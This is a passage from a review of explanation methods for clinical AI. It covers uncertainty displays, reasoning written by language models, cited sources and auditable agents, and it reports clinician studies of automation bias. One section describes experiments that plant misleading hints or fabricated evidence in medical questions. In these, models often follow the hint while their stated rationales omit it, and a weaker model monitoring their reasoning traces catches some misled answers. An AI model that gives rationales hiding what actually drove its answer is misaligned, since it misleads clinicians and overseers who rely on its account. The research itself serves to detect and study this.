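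The software can also refer uncertain cases for a second automatic check. Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025), in *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system*, added such a check to COMPOSER. Scores above 0.75 trigger an alert directly. For scores between 0.5 and 0.75, a language model searches the patient's notes for signs of sepsis and of conditions that resemble it. An alert follows only if severe sepsis is among the five most likely explanations and the language model finds a suspicion of bacterial infection. In 1,746 emergency visits, the share of alerts that were correct rose from 22.6% to 52.9%, while the share of sepsis cases caught barely changed (72.9% vs. 72.1%). Results were similar in 754 visits after the system went live.

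Referring a case to a clinician may not restore the judgement she would have made without AI. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) asked 259 US clinicians to treat hypothetical patients with acute respiratory failure. The possible causes were pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, and a patient could have more than one. Each clinician treated three patients without AI and then six with it. The researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see every prediction. For the other 134, they replaced some predictions with a message that the model "defers to you". Because the researchers knew the true diagnoses, they could hide every wrong prediction and only a few correct ones, which no real system could do.

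The results for the conditions with these mostly wrong predictions were:

| What the clinician saw | Correct treatment decisions | Missed treatment, when needed | Unnecessary treatment, when not needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| Prediction shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| Prediction withheld | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions prevented the extra unnecessary treatment but not the extra missed treatment. Clinicians had confirmed beforehand that a deferral was not a prediction either way, but they may still have taken it as a sign that the condition was absent. They may also have focused on the conditions for which they saw a prediction. Among clinicians who had never used a decision support tool, the rate of missed treatment was 13 percentage points higher than without AI, compared with 2 points higher among those who had. The experienced group was also older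 and included more physicians, so experience may not explain the difference.

### What clinicians did when they saw the uncertainty

Showing a model's uncertainty should lead clinicians to rely less on outputs that are likely to be wrong, but recent clinical studies offer little evidence that it does. In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), five medical experts looked at images of blood cells with the model's prediction and an uncertainty score. They agreed with the model in 12 of their 30 responses to wrong predictions. The study did not test experts without the scores, so it can't show whether the scores reduced this agreement.

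In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, nine physicians made 270 assessments of AI-drawn outlines of diseased areas on MRI scans, with and without a display of uncertainty. With the display, their average trust rose from 3.2 to 3.8 out of 5, and their review time fell from 45.2 to 38.6 seconds. Trust rose most among residents, from 2.8 to 3.7. These averages combine good and bad outlines, so the physicians may have come to trust both more.

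*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) summarises two encouraging studies. In a skin cancer screening task, people relied on the AI more appropriately when they saw uncertainty as a frequency, such as "4 in 10". In the other study, information about uncertainty prompted more careful reasoning and reduced over-reliance, but the 17 participants were lay people.

A list of options can also convey uncertainty. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, tested lists with 228 US critical care physicians, who chose fluids and blood pressure drugs for patients with complex sepsis. The researchers randomly assigned each physician to see one recommended treatment, two or three options to consider, or one to three options to avoid. Five sepsis experts rated the possible treatments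 beforehand.

Physicians chose an optimal treatment in 56.3% of decisions when the AI gave a single recommendation, 47.9% when it gave options to consider and 42.9% when it gave options to avoid, compared with 47.1% without AI. Only the difference between the single recommendation and the options to avoid was statistically significant. The advice was often poor, and always following the single recommendation would have been right only 31.8% of the time. Many physicians seem to have used it as a starting point. When it was poor, those who chose a treatment close to it did much better than those who chose one further away.

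Physicians who saw options to consider chose one of them in 38.5% of decisions, compared with 15.6% for unaided physicians. The increase was similar whether the options were good or poor. One participant wrote, "It is frustrating to get opposing recommendations with similar confidence." The options were the treatments with the lowest predicted risk of death, not conformal lists with a guaranteed rate. Still, the result is a reason to test whether longer lists make physicians more careful before relying on them for that purpose.

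UCSF's *Transforming Clinical Decision Support Systems* is a planned randomised study of about 100 clinicians. It will compare AI predictions with and without 95% intervals in eight simulated cases of chest pain or breathlessness. Half of the predictions will be deliberately misleading, so the study should show whether intervals help clinicians recover from bad advice. Its registry entry lists it as not yet open to participants.

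## Written reasoning and source links from language models

A language model can give the ward doctor reasons in ordinary sentences. It writes text in small pieces, each depending on everything before it, and developers can prompt or train it to write out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it answers. For the ward patient, a model might write that a high lactate and a fast heartbeat point to poor circulation caused by infection, and conclude that she probably has sepsis.

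### Why written reasons may be incomplete

A language model's rationale comes from the same network as its answer, but it is not a record of the network's calculations. The model has learned from many texts in which people justify medical conclusions, so it can write a convincing justification whether or not the reasons it gives affected its answer. Reasoning written before the answer can influence it, because the model takes its own earlier words as input. But so can anything else in the input, even if the reasoning doesn't mention it. For example, if a colleague has written "probably sepsis" in the patient's notes, the model may rely on that opinion but mention only lactate and heart rate.

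Many current models write a long reasoning trace and a shorter response. As Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026) point out in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, the companies that run the leading models withhold the full trace, so a hospital usually sees only the response.

### Planting a hint

Researchers plant hints to test whether a model's written rationale omits something that influenced its answer. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that favours a different option. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably caused the change, and the researchers check whether the rationale mentions it. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) used the hint "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is", followed by the option. It used a second language model to judge the rationales, because a keyword search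 would also count those that mention the hint only in a final comparison.

*Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) disguises its hints as clinical context, such as a colleague's opinion or a patient's belief. Such hints are closer to what a model would find in a real record.

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 medical exam questions with explicit hints added. When the hint was wrong, the models chose the hinted option in 74% to 85% of cases, and their accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points. Claude mentioned the wrong hint in about half of its explanations but still followed wrong hints about as often as the other two models, which almost never mentioned them. A reader of an explanation that omits the hint would not know why the model chose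 its answer, even though a model trained to follow instructions might be expected to obey a line that begins "Hint:".

Linzmayer and Elhadad ran a much larger test, with 8,627 medical questions and two kinds of misleading sentence. One kind gave fabricated clinical evidence for a wrong option, and the other claimed without evidence that the option was correct. They measured how often three models chose the wrong option and, for 1,153 of the questions, how often the response did not mention the misleading sentence.

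| Model | Chose the option after fabricated evidence | Chose it after a bare assertion | Response omitted the evidence | Response omitted the assertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 63% | 73% | 10% | 73% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 43% | 62% | 54% | 93% |
| GPT-5.4 | 21% | 49% | 52% | 87% |

The bare assertion misled every model more often, and the responses mentioned it less often. In the two models that expose their reasoning traces, the traces were far more informative than the responses, omitting the misleading sentence only 2% to 19% of the time.

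GPT-5.4 chose the wrong option in 61% of the responses that did not mention the assertion, but in only 2% of those that did not mention the fabricated evidence, so it had usually ignored that evidence. A clinician who sees no mention of a colleague's note therefore can't tell whether the model disregarded it or followed it. An assertion credited to an authority raised the rate at which GPT-5.4 chose the wrong option by 71 percentage points, compared with only 4 points for the same assertion from a patient.

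Linzmayer and Elhadad also had a weaker language model look for misled answers without seeing the hint. With false alarms set at 5% of normal answers, it caught 46% of misled answers when it read gpt-oss-120b's traces, and 78% when it also had a description of typical warning signs. It never caught more than 32% from responses alone. The 78% is probably optimistic because the researchers derived the warning signs from the same data. Still, a hospital that buys a model without access to its traces seems to give up much of its ability to detect such errors.

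The rates depend on the wording of the hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) compared six kinds of hint, including a claim that the model had chosen the option in an earlier conversation and an answer key hidden in the question's metadata. The paper notes that its hints were worded more explicitly than those in earlier work, which may have made models follow and mention them more often. Linzmayer and Elhadad cite general-knowledge tests from 2025 in which the rate at which reasoning models disclosed a hint that had influenced their answer was often below 20%.

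Researchers also disagree about whether a model's written reasoning is unfaithful when it omits a hint that influenced the answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that such reasoning can still be faithful. For example, a hint might lead a model to give more weight to one symptom, and the reasoning might correctly report that the symptom decided the answer.

One of Linzmayer and Elhadad's experiments gives this view some support. They took 40 traces in which the smallest model had chosen the wrong option without mentioning the hint. They cut each trace at many points, attached the opening part to the same question without the hint, and had the model finish the answer 30 times. The model chose the wrong option more often when the opening part was longer, so the reasoning text was helping to produce the answer. The chance of the wrong answer typically reached 50% about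 a third of the way through the trace after fabricated evidence, and almost three-quarters of the way through after a bare assertion. But the traces didn't mention the hint, and the ward doctor needs to know that the model was following her colleague.

### Changing or removing what the model cites

Another test changes the facts of the case. In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) edited medical exam questions, for instance by changing "reports fever" to "does not report fever" or by altering the patient's age. Across 11 open models, the reasoning did not reflect the edit and the answer stayed the same in 72.9% of cases. One question asked which drug prevents acute mountain sickness. When the researchers changed "acute" to "chronic", a small Llama model still wrote about acute sickness and chose the same drug.

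Two clinicians reviewed 197 edited questions and judged that keeping the original answer was defensible in 98.5% of them. But a clinician who reads the reasoning may assume that the model took the new finding into account. Some models may have done so without restating it, although using a second language model to assess the text by its meaning gave a similar figure of 74.3%.

The researchers also deleted, reordered or altered steps in the reasoning, which changed accuracy by at most 1.6 percentage points in 11 of 14 models. However, the models still had access to the question and may have worked out the answer again. Xu, Gao and colleagues call the reasoning "decorative", meaning it does not drive the answer. This is a weaker claim than saying the reasoning misdescribes how the model reached its answer. None of the open models had more than 14 billion parameters, so the results may not apply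 to today's leading models.

*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* took each clinical concept that a model had cited, removed it from the question, and asked again. Only 23.3% of the removals changed the answer. In a case about a newborn, removing a heart defect changed GPT-4o-mini's answer, but removing the cleft palate did not. Afolabi and colleagues blanked out the text behind each reasoning step, and about 10% of removals changed the answer.

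These tests probably understate how much the models used what they cited. For example, hiding the ward patient's heart rate would lower her predicted risk but leave the alert in place, so the test would count her heart rate as irrelevant. This may also help explain why removals changed fewer correct answers (21%) than incorrect ones (40%), since an easy case often has several findings that each point to the right answer.

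Asking a second model is not a reliable way to check the first model's reasons either. In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, pairs of models gave the same answer 81% of the time, but the concepts they cited overlapped by only 9%. Differences in wording may explain part of this gap, because repeated runs of the same model overlapped by only 3% to 14%.

### Retrieving sources and citing them

Some systems also give clinicians published sources they can check. In retrieval-augmented generation, software searches a collection of documents and passes the most relevant passages to a language model, which writes an answer that cites them. Alu and Oluwadare (2026) propose such a system for hospitals in *An auditable and source-verified framework for clinical AI decision support*. They have not built or tested it, but they describe each step in enough detail to show where errors could enter.

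Suppose the ward doctor asks how quickly to give the patient fluids. The proposed system would first turn her question and the relevant parts of the record into a search. Clinical shorthand makes this difficult because "MS" can mean multiple sclerosis or mitral stenosis, a narrowed heart valve. The system would use standard medical vocabularies to match each term to a concept. If it chose the wrong concept, or if the record omitted a diagnosis, every later step would rely on evidence for a different kind of patient.

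The software then retrieves passages from a curated library, in which each item is labelled with its date, source and strength of evidence. The proposal combines several search methods and discards passages with low relevance scores. A search can still miss the most important passage or return one that doesn't apply. In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (2025), experts checked answers by hand and found that 97.1% of GPT-4o's statements were factually correct when they cited a relevant retrieved passage. Accuracy was lowest when models used evidence they had generated themselves. The experts separately counted how often models did not use relevant passages that the search had found.

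A language model can attach a source to each claim in its answer, but it may invent the source or cite a real one that does not support the claim. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) checked for both problems in answers to unsolved biomedical research questions. Nearly all of DeepSeek-V4's citations were real. Of those, only 41% fully supported the claim, 46% partly supported it and 13% did not support it. For Qwen3.6, the figures were 30%, 50% and 20%. Language models judged the support from titles and abstracts, so they may have missed evidence elsewhere in the papers.

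Clinicians may not notice when the sources a language model cites don't support its answer. *Verified Misguidance* (2026) cites an earlier audit in which up to 90% of language models' medical responses were not fully supported by their sources. It also cites evidence that people find an answer more credible when it has more citations, whether or not the citations support it. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) warns that working links to relevant pages can also create false confidence.

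The last step is to check that each passage supports its claim. In Alu and Oluwadare's design, a second AI agent does this before the clinician sees the answer. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) tests how well models can back each claim with a word-for-word quote. Ordinary software can confirm that the quote appears in the source. A language model then decides whether the quote supports the claim. The researchers validated this model against human judgements.

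A genuine quote can still mislead. Suppose a guideline recommends rapid fluids for patients with a high lactate but advises caution in heart failure. An answer could quote the recommendation accurately and leave out the warning.

Even when a cited passage supports a recommendation, the citation does not show that the model used the passage to reach it. Alu and Oluwadare intend their model to reason only from the retrieved passages, but they have not shown that it would ignore what it learned in training. Their system would log the question, the passages and the reasoning steps for later review. The logged question and passages would be reliable, but the reasoning steps could have the same omissions as any other written rationale. They plan to test the system on exam questions with and without the checking agent, and then to study 50 to 60 clinicians using it.

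### Linking each summary sentence to the record

Language models also summarise patient records, which can run to hundreds of pages. A citation to a long note leaves the clinician to search for the relevant line. Parambath, Pulpo and Hartman (2026), in *Sentence-Level Provenance for AI Medical Record Summarization in a Click-to-Inspect Interface*, tested a screen on which every sentence of a summary is a link. Clicking a sentence opens the original note beside the summary, scrolls to the matching sentence and highlights it.

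The software turns each sentence into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then uses cosine similarity to compare each summary sentence with every sentence in the source note. It links the summary sentence to the closest match. If the similarity is at least 0.70, the software classes the summary sentence as "verified", and otherwise as "unverified". The researchers chose this threshold after clinicians reviewed the quality of matches, but they did not validate it statistically.

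Between November 2023 and January 2024, 46 medical students, residents and senior doctors in the United States tried the screen in video sessions of about 30 minutes. They read summaries of two invented patients and chose which statements to check. They rated the screen an average of 86 out of 100 on a standard usability scale. When asked how likely they were to recommend it, 22 answered 9 or 10 and six answered 6 or below. Participants said they could check surprising or important statements without losing their place.

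The study did not measure whether doctors checked statements faster or caught more errors. All three researchers disclose that they hold shares in the company that developed the screen. The label "verified" is also too strong for the method, because "She has had sepsis" and "She has not had sepsis" share most of their words and could receive a high similarity score. Each summary sentence links to only one source sentence, even if it combines information from several. If the summary leaves out the patient's penicillin allergy, the doctor has no link that would reveal the omission.

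### Recording a probability for every option

*Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes Decision2Care, a system that works through a case by asking a model a series of questions with fixed answer options, without using written rationales. Some questions offer a list, such as possible diagnoses, and the model gives a probability for each option. Others are yes-or-no questions, such as whether to order a particular blood test. A separate program then applies fixed rules, choosing the most probable action from a list and ordering a test if its probability is at least 0.5. The system logs each question, the information available at that point, the probabilities and the rule.

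The researchers tested the system on the records of 546 emergency admissions to a Boston hospital, covering 12 diseases. One patient had abdominal pain soon after an operation to remove the gallbladder. The system first gave a probability of 0.89 to an inflamed gallbladder, even though the organ had been removed, and 0.05 to a blood clot in the lungs, which was the correct diagnosis. The clot's probability rose to 0.45 after an abdominal CT scan and to 0.96 after a chest CT scan. A reviewer can see both the early mistake and the result that corrected it.

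Decision2Care was right in 86.5% of cases. An agent that writes out its reasoning, run with three different language models, was right in 86.1%, 89.9% and 91.7%. Decision2Care took a median of 2.2 seconds per case, while the other agent took more than 90, so it is practical for reviewers to remove a result and run a case again. In the 37 pancreatitis cases that included lipase and amylase, the enzymes doctors use to diagnose it, removing those results lowered accuracy by 54 percentage points. Removing any other source of information made no difference. This is better evidence of what the system relied on than a written statement that the enzymes were important.

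The researchers also used the system's confidence in its final diagnosis to decide which cases a clinician should review. At a threshold of 0.70, the system kept 269 cases and diagnosed 265 correctly. The four errors all involved the gallbladder, bile ducts or pancreas, and in each, a single imaging report had raised the confidence from 0.23–0.47 to 0.72–0.85.

When the researchers removed that report, the system reached the recorded diagnosis in three of the four cases. The exception was a patient with pancreatitis whose ultrasound report described findings "compatible with acute cholecystitis", an inflamed gallbladder. The system had followed this wording and never ordered pancreatic enzyme tests. Adding the patient's lipase result did not change the diagnosis, but it lowered the confidence to 0.62, low enough that the case would have gone to a clinician.

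One of the other three cases involved a scan taken the day after gallbladder surgery. The system diagnosed the bleeding that the report described, while the hospital had recorded the inflammation that led to the operation, so this may not have been a mistake in the usual sense.

Bao and colleagues also compared Decision2Care with three intensive-care clinicians at predicting whether patients would die. They chose 72 cases, deliberately including a high share that the system had got wrong. Each clinician could read every record, a median of 124 per case, while the system had read about half of them. After adjusting for how they had chosen the cases, the researchers estimated an area under the curve for death within 30 days of 0.90 for the system and 0.88 to 0.93 for the clinicians. For death within 90 days, they estimated 0.84 for the system and 0.82 to 0.89 for the clinicians. With so few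 cases, the comparison can't rule out a moderate difference in either direction.

The log shows what the model considered, and rerunning a case shows which results mattered, but the log does not show how the model turns a record into probabilities. The system can't choose an option that its developers left off the list. The researchers have not checked whether its diagnostic confidence is well calibrated. All the tests used past records, and none examined whether clinicians catch more errors with the log.

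### Stating when each treatment applies

*An auditable conditional-strategy framework for open-ended decision-making in complex lung cancer* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes MedGPT Clinical Explorer (MCE), a system that plans for decisions that depend on facts nobody knows yet. For each possible treatment, its plan lists what must be true before the treatment can go ahead, what would rule it out, and what to do instead. This gives clinicians guidance for when those facts become known, which a list of probabilities does not provide.

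In one example, a 68-year-old patient's lung cancer may have returned after surgery, and the patient has scarred lungs and needs oxygen all the time. MCE ranked cautious local radiotherapy first. If a biopsy confirms the cancer and tests show that the lungs can tolerate treatment, the plan goes ahead or allows for more intensive treatment. If not, it moves to palliative radiotherapy or supportive care. If the results are unclear, the doctors keep to the more cautious option and reassess.

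For the ward patient, a record like Decision2Care's might show that the probability of pneumonia fell from 0.48 to 0.10 after a clear chest X-ray. A plan like MCE's would state before the X-ray that a clear result should lead the doctor to look for a urinary infection. The doctor can challenge that condition before anyone acts on it. But a language-model system wrote the plan, and the conditions it states may not have produced its ranking. An auditor could test this by changing the X-ray result in the record and checking whether the new plan follows the old condition.

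Wang and colleagues asked 250 physicians from 98 institutions to each write treatment plans for nine cases, three without help, three with a search tool that used the same medical library as MCE, and three with MCE. Senior specialists had set out beforehand what a good plan for each case should contain. The plans scored an average of 53.4 out of 100 without help, 61.1 with the search tool and 66.3 with MCE. The gains were largest for naming alternative treatments and the conditions for using them. Since both tools used the same library, the 5-point advantage over the search tool probably came from how MCE organises the information.

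The score measures how much of the required content a plan includes, and MCE organises its output around the same kind of content. A higher score therefore does not show that patients would receive better treatment, and the study did not follow any patients. Plans that MCE wrote alone in the same format scored 19 points higher than those of physicians who used it. Those physicians may have overlooked some of its suggestions, disagreed with them, or thought them too obvious to write down.

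## What explanations do to clinicians' decisions

An explanation of the 40% score could change how much the ward doctor trusts the system, how often her decisions are right, how often she accepts correct advice, and how often she rejects wrong advice. Researchers need to measure all four separately, because one can improve while another gets worse.

Suppose a model advises doctors whether to treat 100 patients for sepsis and is right about 80 of them. Without explanations, the doctors accept 90% of the correct advice and reject 70% of the wrong advice, so they make the right decision for 72 + 14 = 86 patients. Adding explanations makes all the advice more convincing, so the doctors accept 95% of the correct advice but reject only 55% of the wrong advice. They now make the right decision for 76 + 11 = 87 patients. Trust and accuracy have both risen, but the doctors follow nine wrong recommendations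 instead of six.

Helping clinicians reject wrong advice is the hardest test of an explanation, because the clinician has to find evidence against the advice while the explanation usually presents evidence for it. The explanation also describes the faulty calculation that produced the advice. Of the 51 imaging studies that Ud Din and colleagues reviewed, only six set out to measure whether explanations made clinicians less likely to accept wrong predictions.

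### Melanoma diagnosis with and without explanations

*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025) asked 76 dermatologists to tell melanomas from harmless moles in magnified photographs. Each dermatologist first diagnosed 16 lesions, half of them melanomas, with only the AI's diagnosis to help. They then diagnosed the same lesions again with the AI's diagnosis and an explanation, which named a visual feature dermatologists use and marked where it appeared.

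Dermatologists' balanced accuracy (the average of the share of melanomas and the share of moles they identified correctly) rose from 79.9% with the AI alone to 82.7% with explanations, a statistically significant difference. One more correct image raises a dermatologist's score by 6.25 points, so the gain is about one extra correct image for every two dermatologists. With explanations, 34 dermatologists did better, 20 did worse and 22 did the same.

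All the dermatologists used the AI without explanations first, so some of the gain may have come from practice or from seeing the images a second time. Chanda and colleagues think the dermatologists are unlikely to have remembered the images, and cite research showing that radiologists recognise few scans they have seen before. They acknowledge that the dermatologists may have been more careful in one phase than in the other. A comparison group that used the AI without explanations both times would have shown how much scores rise without them.

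The researchers also tracked the dermatologists' eyes, using webcams for 51 of them and a more precise device for the other 25. Balanced accuracy rose from 77.8% to 81.0% in the webcam group. It rose from 84.0% to 86.3% in the other group, but that increase could be due to chance in a group that small. Explanations seemed to require more attention. When dermatologists agreed with the AI, their gaze paused an average of 14.2 times per image without explanations and 16.7 times with them. When they disagreed, the averages were 19.6 and 22.7. In the cases the AI got wrong, the researchers found no significant difference between the phases with and without explanations.

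An earlier study by the same group found no significant gain in accuracy from explanations. Chanda and colleagues suggest that it gave dermatologists too much to read, because it showed every explanation the system produced, including low-confidence ones. The 2025 version showed only the most confident explanation.

### Three formats for a language model's diagnosis

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) compared explanation formats in a randomised trial with 101 US radiologists. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 patients from a short description and at least one CT or MRI image, which gave 2,020 assessments. The cases came from a *New England Journal of Medicine* quiz, but the radiologists had to type a diagnosis instead of choosing from a list.

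One group worked without AI. The others saw output from GPT-4 in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with a short reason for each, or step-by-step reasoning that led to one diagnosis. The researchers did not correct GPT-4's mistakes.

| Format | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI | How often radiologists gave GPT-4's wrong diagnosis |
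|---|---|---|---|
| Plain diagnosis | 75% | 5.0 points | 25% to 31% |
| List of five | 65% (first choice) | 2.5 points | 63% to 80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant. Step-by-step reasoning also beat the plain diagnosis by 7.2 points and the list by 9.7. But GPT-4 was itself more accurate when it wrote out its reasoning, so radiologists in that group received better advice as well as a longer explanation.

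Spitzer and colleagues tried to separate the two effects. Step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage after they adjusted for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct. They also compared the formats using only cases in which GPT-4 was equally right or equally wrong in all three. In those cases, radiologists were right about 78% of the time without AI, 90% with the plain diagnosis, 96% with the list and 94% with step-by-step reasoning, and step-by-step reasoning had no significant effect. The researchers point out that this comparison leaves out the cases where AI help made the most difference. In another analysis, which adjusted for the radiologists' experience and skills, the advantage of step-by-step reasoning over the plain diagnosis was no longer significant at the 5% level.

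They conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors recognise and correct the model's errors. The last column of the table supports this only when the reasoning is compared with the list. Radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw a plain diagnosis. When GPT-4's diagnosis was right, radiologists who saw its reasoning agreed with it 91% of the time if the reasoning was correct and 94% if it was not. This suggests that many of them were not checking the steps closely. All these figures rest on only 20 cases. GPT-4 got just four of them wrong when it reasoned step by step, and the wrong cases differed between formats.

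The list probably did worst at preventing errors because it looked complete. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a doctor who sees five possibilities may stop looking for others.

### Insulin doses and faulty explanations

*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI that recommended a treatment instead of a diagnosis. Eight clinicians chose insulin doses for 40 hospital patients in three rounds at least a week apart. They worked without AI in the first round, saw the AI's recommended dose in the second, and saw the dose with an explanation in the third. A panel of three specialists set the reference doses.

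| | No AI | AI dose | AI dose and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error, in units of insulin | 1.14 | 1.01 | 0.89 |
| Doctors' confidence, out of 10 | 7.18 | 7.79 | 8.49 |

Doctors were significantly more accurate when they saw the AI's dose with an explanation than when they had no AI. However, the difference between seeing the dose with an explanation and without one was not significant, and the doctors were seeing the same cases for the third time when they got the explanations. The study is therefore only weak evidence that the explanations themselves improved the doses. The improvement came mainly from the four junior doctors, who had one to three years of experience. The four senior doctors changed their doses little, although they also became more confident.

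The researchers then tested whether doctors would benefit from any explanation, good or bad. In ten cases, without the doctors' knowledge, they kept the AI's dose but scrambled the explanation so that it matched findings with the wrong effects. The benefit of AI help shrank and sometimes reversed, especially for junior doctors. The benefit score combines accuracy and confidence, so part of the fall may reflect doctors who noticed something odd and sensibly became less sure.

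The study also shows how making an explanation more plausible can make it less faithful. He and colleagues built medical rules into the method that generates the explanations. In one case, a patient's insulin was halved before lunch and his blood glucose rose after lunch. The original explanation showed this combination lowering the recommended dose, which makes no medical sense. With the rules added, the explanation showed it raising the dose, but the model that calculated the dose had not changed. If the combination really had lowered that model's recommended dose, the corrected explanation would hide a fault that the doctor needed to know about.

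### When the advice is wrong

Clinicians are prone to automation bias even without explanations. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. They saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

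In one experiment, inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. The share fell from 81.3% to 24.8% for moderately experienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% for very experienced ones. The experiment didn't test explanations, so it shows how much wrong suggestions mislead radiologists but not whether explanations help. It probably exaggerates the effect, since real products make fewer errors and the radiologists knew that no patient would be affected.

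A system can also mislead clinicians when it fails to flag a cancer. Sánchez cites a study in which ten British breast-screening readers looked at 60 examinations with and without AI. Of the cancers the AI missed, the readers typically caught 71% on their own but only 39% with the AI. When the AI misses a cancer, there is usually no highlight or alert to explain.

Training does not seem to remove the bias. In a randomised trial that Sánchez describes, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI received language-model advice, either unaltered or with deliberate errors in three of six cases. Those given the erroneous advice reasoned less accurately. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course helped. In another experiment, wrong advice did similar harm whether physicians thought it came from an AI or a human expert, so the bias may be partly a general tendency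 to follow advice.

The best-known test of whether explanations protect clinicians from biased AI is *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, published in *JAMA* in 2023. Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 US clinicians to diagnose hypothetical patients with acute respiratory failure, the same task as in their later experiment on withheld predictions. Some of the AI models were deliberately biased, including one that tended to diagnose pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. The researchers randomly assigned clinicians to see the predictions alone or with explanations, which were heatmaps on the chest X-ray. The biased models' heatmaps highlighted areas irrelevant to the diagnosis, so an attentive clinician had a reason to distrust the models.

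Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. An unbiased model raised this by 2.9 percentage points without heatmaps and 4.4 points with them. A biased model lowered it by 11.3 points without heatmaps and 9.1 points with them. Although the heatmaps displayed the biased model's fault, they did not reliably protect clinicians from it, since the reduction in harm was small enough to be due to chance.

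Other experiments have had mostly similar results. In one described by Ud Din and colleagues, 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions, and neither heatmaps nor heatmaps with numerical scores reduced their reliance on wrong suggestions. The researchers had designed the explanations by hand, so poor output from an explanation method can't account for the result. In an eye-tracking study, physicians looked at explanations no more when the AI's advice was unsafe than when it was safe. In a study of breast cancer diagnosis with 28 clinicians, adding detail to the explanations lowered accuracy.

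In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* (Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues, 2025), ten Italian clinicians each saw ten AI predictions about whether a COVID-19 patient needed a hospital bed, with three kinds of explanation. Half of the predictions were wrong. The clinicians knew that some were wrong, but on average they agreed with 86% of all the predictions. Even if they agreed with every correct prediction, they must also have agreed with 72% of the wrong ones.

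No clinician saw the predictions without explanations, so that figure doesn't show that the explanations caused the agreement. The clinicians also saw all the correct predictions first, which may have built their trust. A prediction counted as "wrong" if it differed from what the hospital had done during the pandemic, and a clinician could reasonably disagree with the hospital's decision. Two clinicians who thought aloud during the survey found the cases with "wrong" predictions harder to classify.

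Explanations that make clinicians compare alternatives have had better results. Ud Din and colleagues describe a "judicial" design, which presents evidence for and against a diagnosis, and another that shows similar past cases. Both improved accuracy, and no other design in the six safety tests had a clearly positive result. Each study had at most 16 participants. Gambetti and colleagues report that less experienced clinicians found the judicial design more mentally demanding.

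Gambetti and colleagues also describe a study of what radiologists learn from an AI system. Radiologists who used a poor system without explanations learned false lessons from it, and explanations reduced this effect. This is a different benefit from catching an error in the current case, but it could matter over a career.

### Small studies and simulated patients

Counts of published results look more favourable than these experiments. In Ud Din and colleagues' review, explanations increased trust in 24 of the 33 studies that measured it directly, and improved decisions in 23 of 34. Of the six studies that tested safety, two found an improvement, two found harm, one found no effect and one had mixed results.

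The figure for decisions overstates what explanations add, because some of the studies compared explained AI with no AI. In one study that the review counts as positive, 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with the prediction and a heatmap. Almost all of the improvement came from the prediction, and the 0.8 points the heatmap added were not statistically significant. When the heatmap led a surgeon to change a decision, the change was wrong 31% of the time.

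Most of the studies are also small, with a median of ten clinicians, and Ud Din and colleagues rated only eight of the 51 as having a low risk of bias. A study with ten clinicians can easily miss a modest benefit or harm. It can also show a large effect by chance, and such effects may be more likely to be published.

In most experiments, clinicians review patient records on a screen with no other patients waiting, and they know that someone is studying their decisions. Only four of the 51 studies took place in real or nearly real clinical work. In one, 45 emergency physicians saw AI predictions with heatmaps while reading chest X-rays for COVID-19, and they did not change their diagnoses even though the model was accurate. Another found a significant improvement in diagnosis across three centres. None of the 51 studies measured patient outcomes or followed clinicians over time.

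Trust is easier to measure than the quality of decisions, because researchers can ask clinicians how much they trust a system. But higher trust is an improvement only if the system is trustworthy, and people are poor judges of how well they understand an explanation. In one study in the review, 27 ophthalmologists often overestimated their understanding of six types of AI output.

The survey by Gambetti and colleagues shows a similar pattern. Clinicians viewed the explained system positively in 20 of the 31 studies and neutrally in the other 11. Favourable views did not always lead to better decisions. In a heart rhythm study, explanations made clinicians more confident but did not change their decisions. In a study of neurological disorders, clinicians tended to perform worse with the formats they found easier to understand.

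### The explanations clinicians prefer

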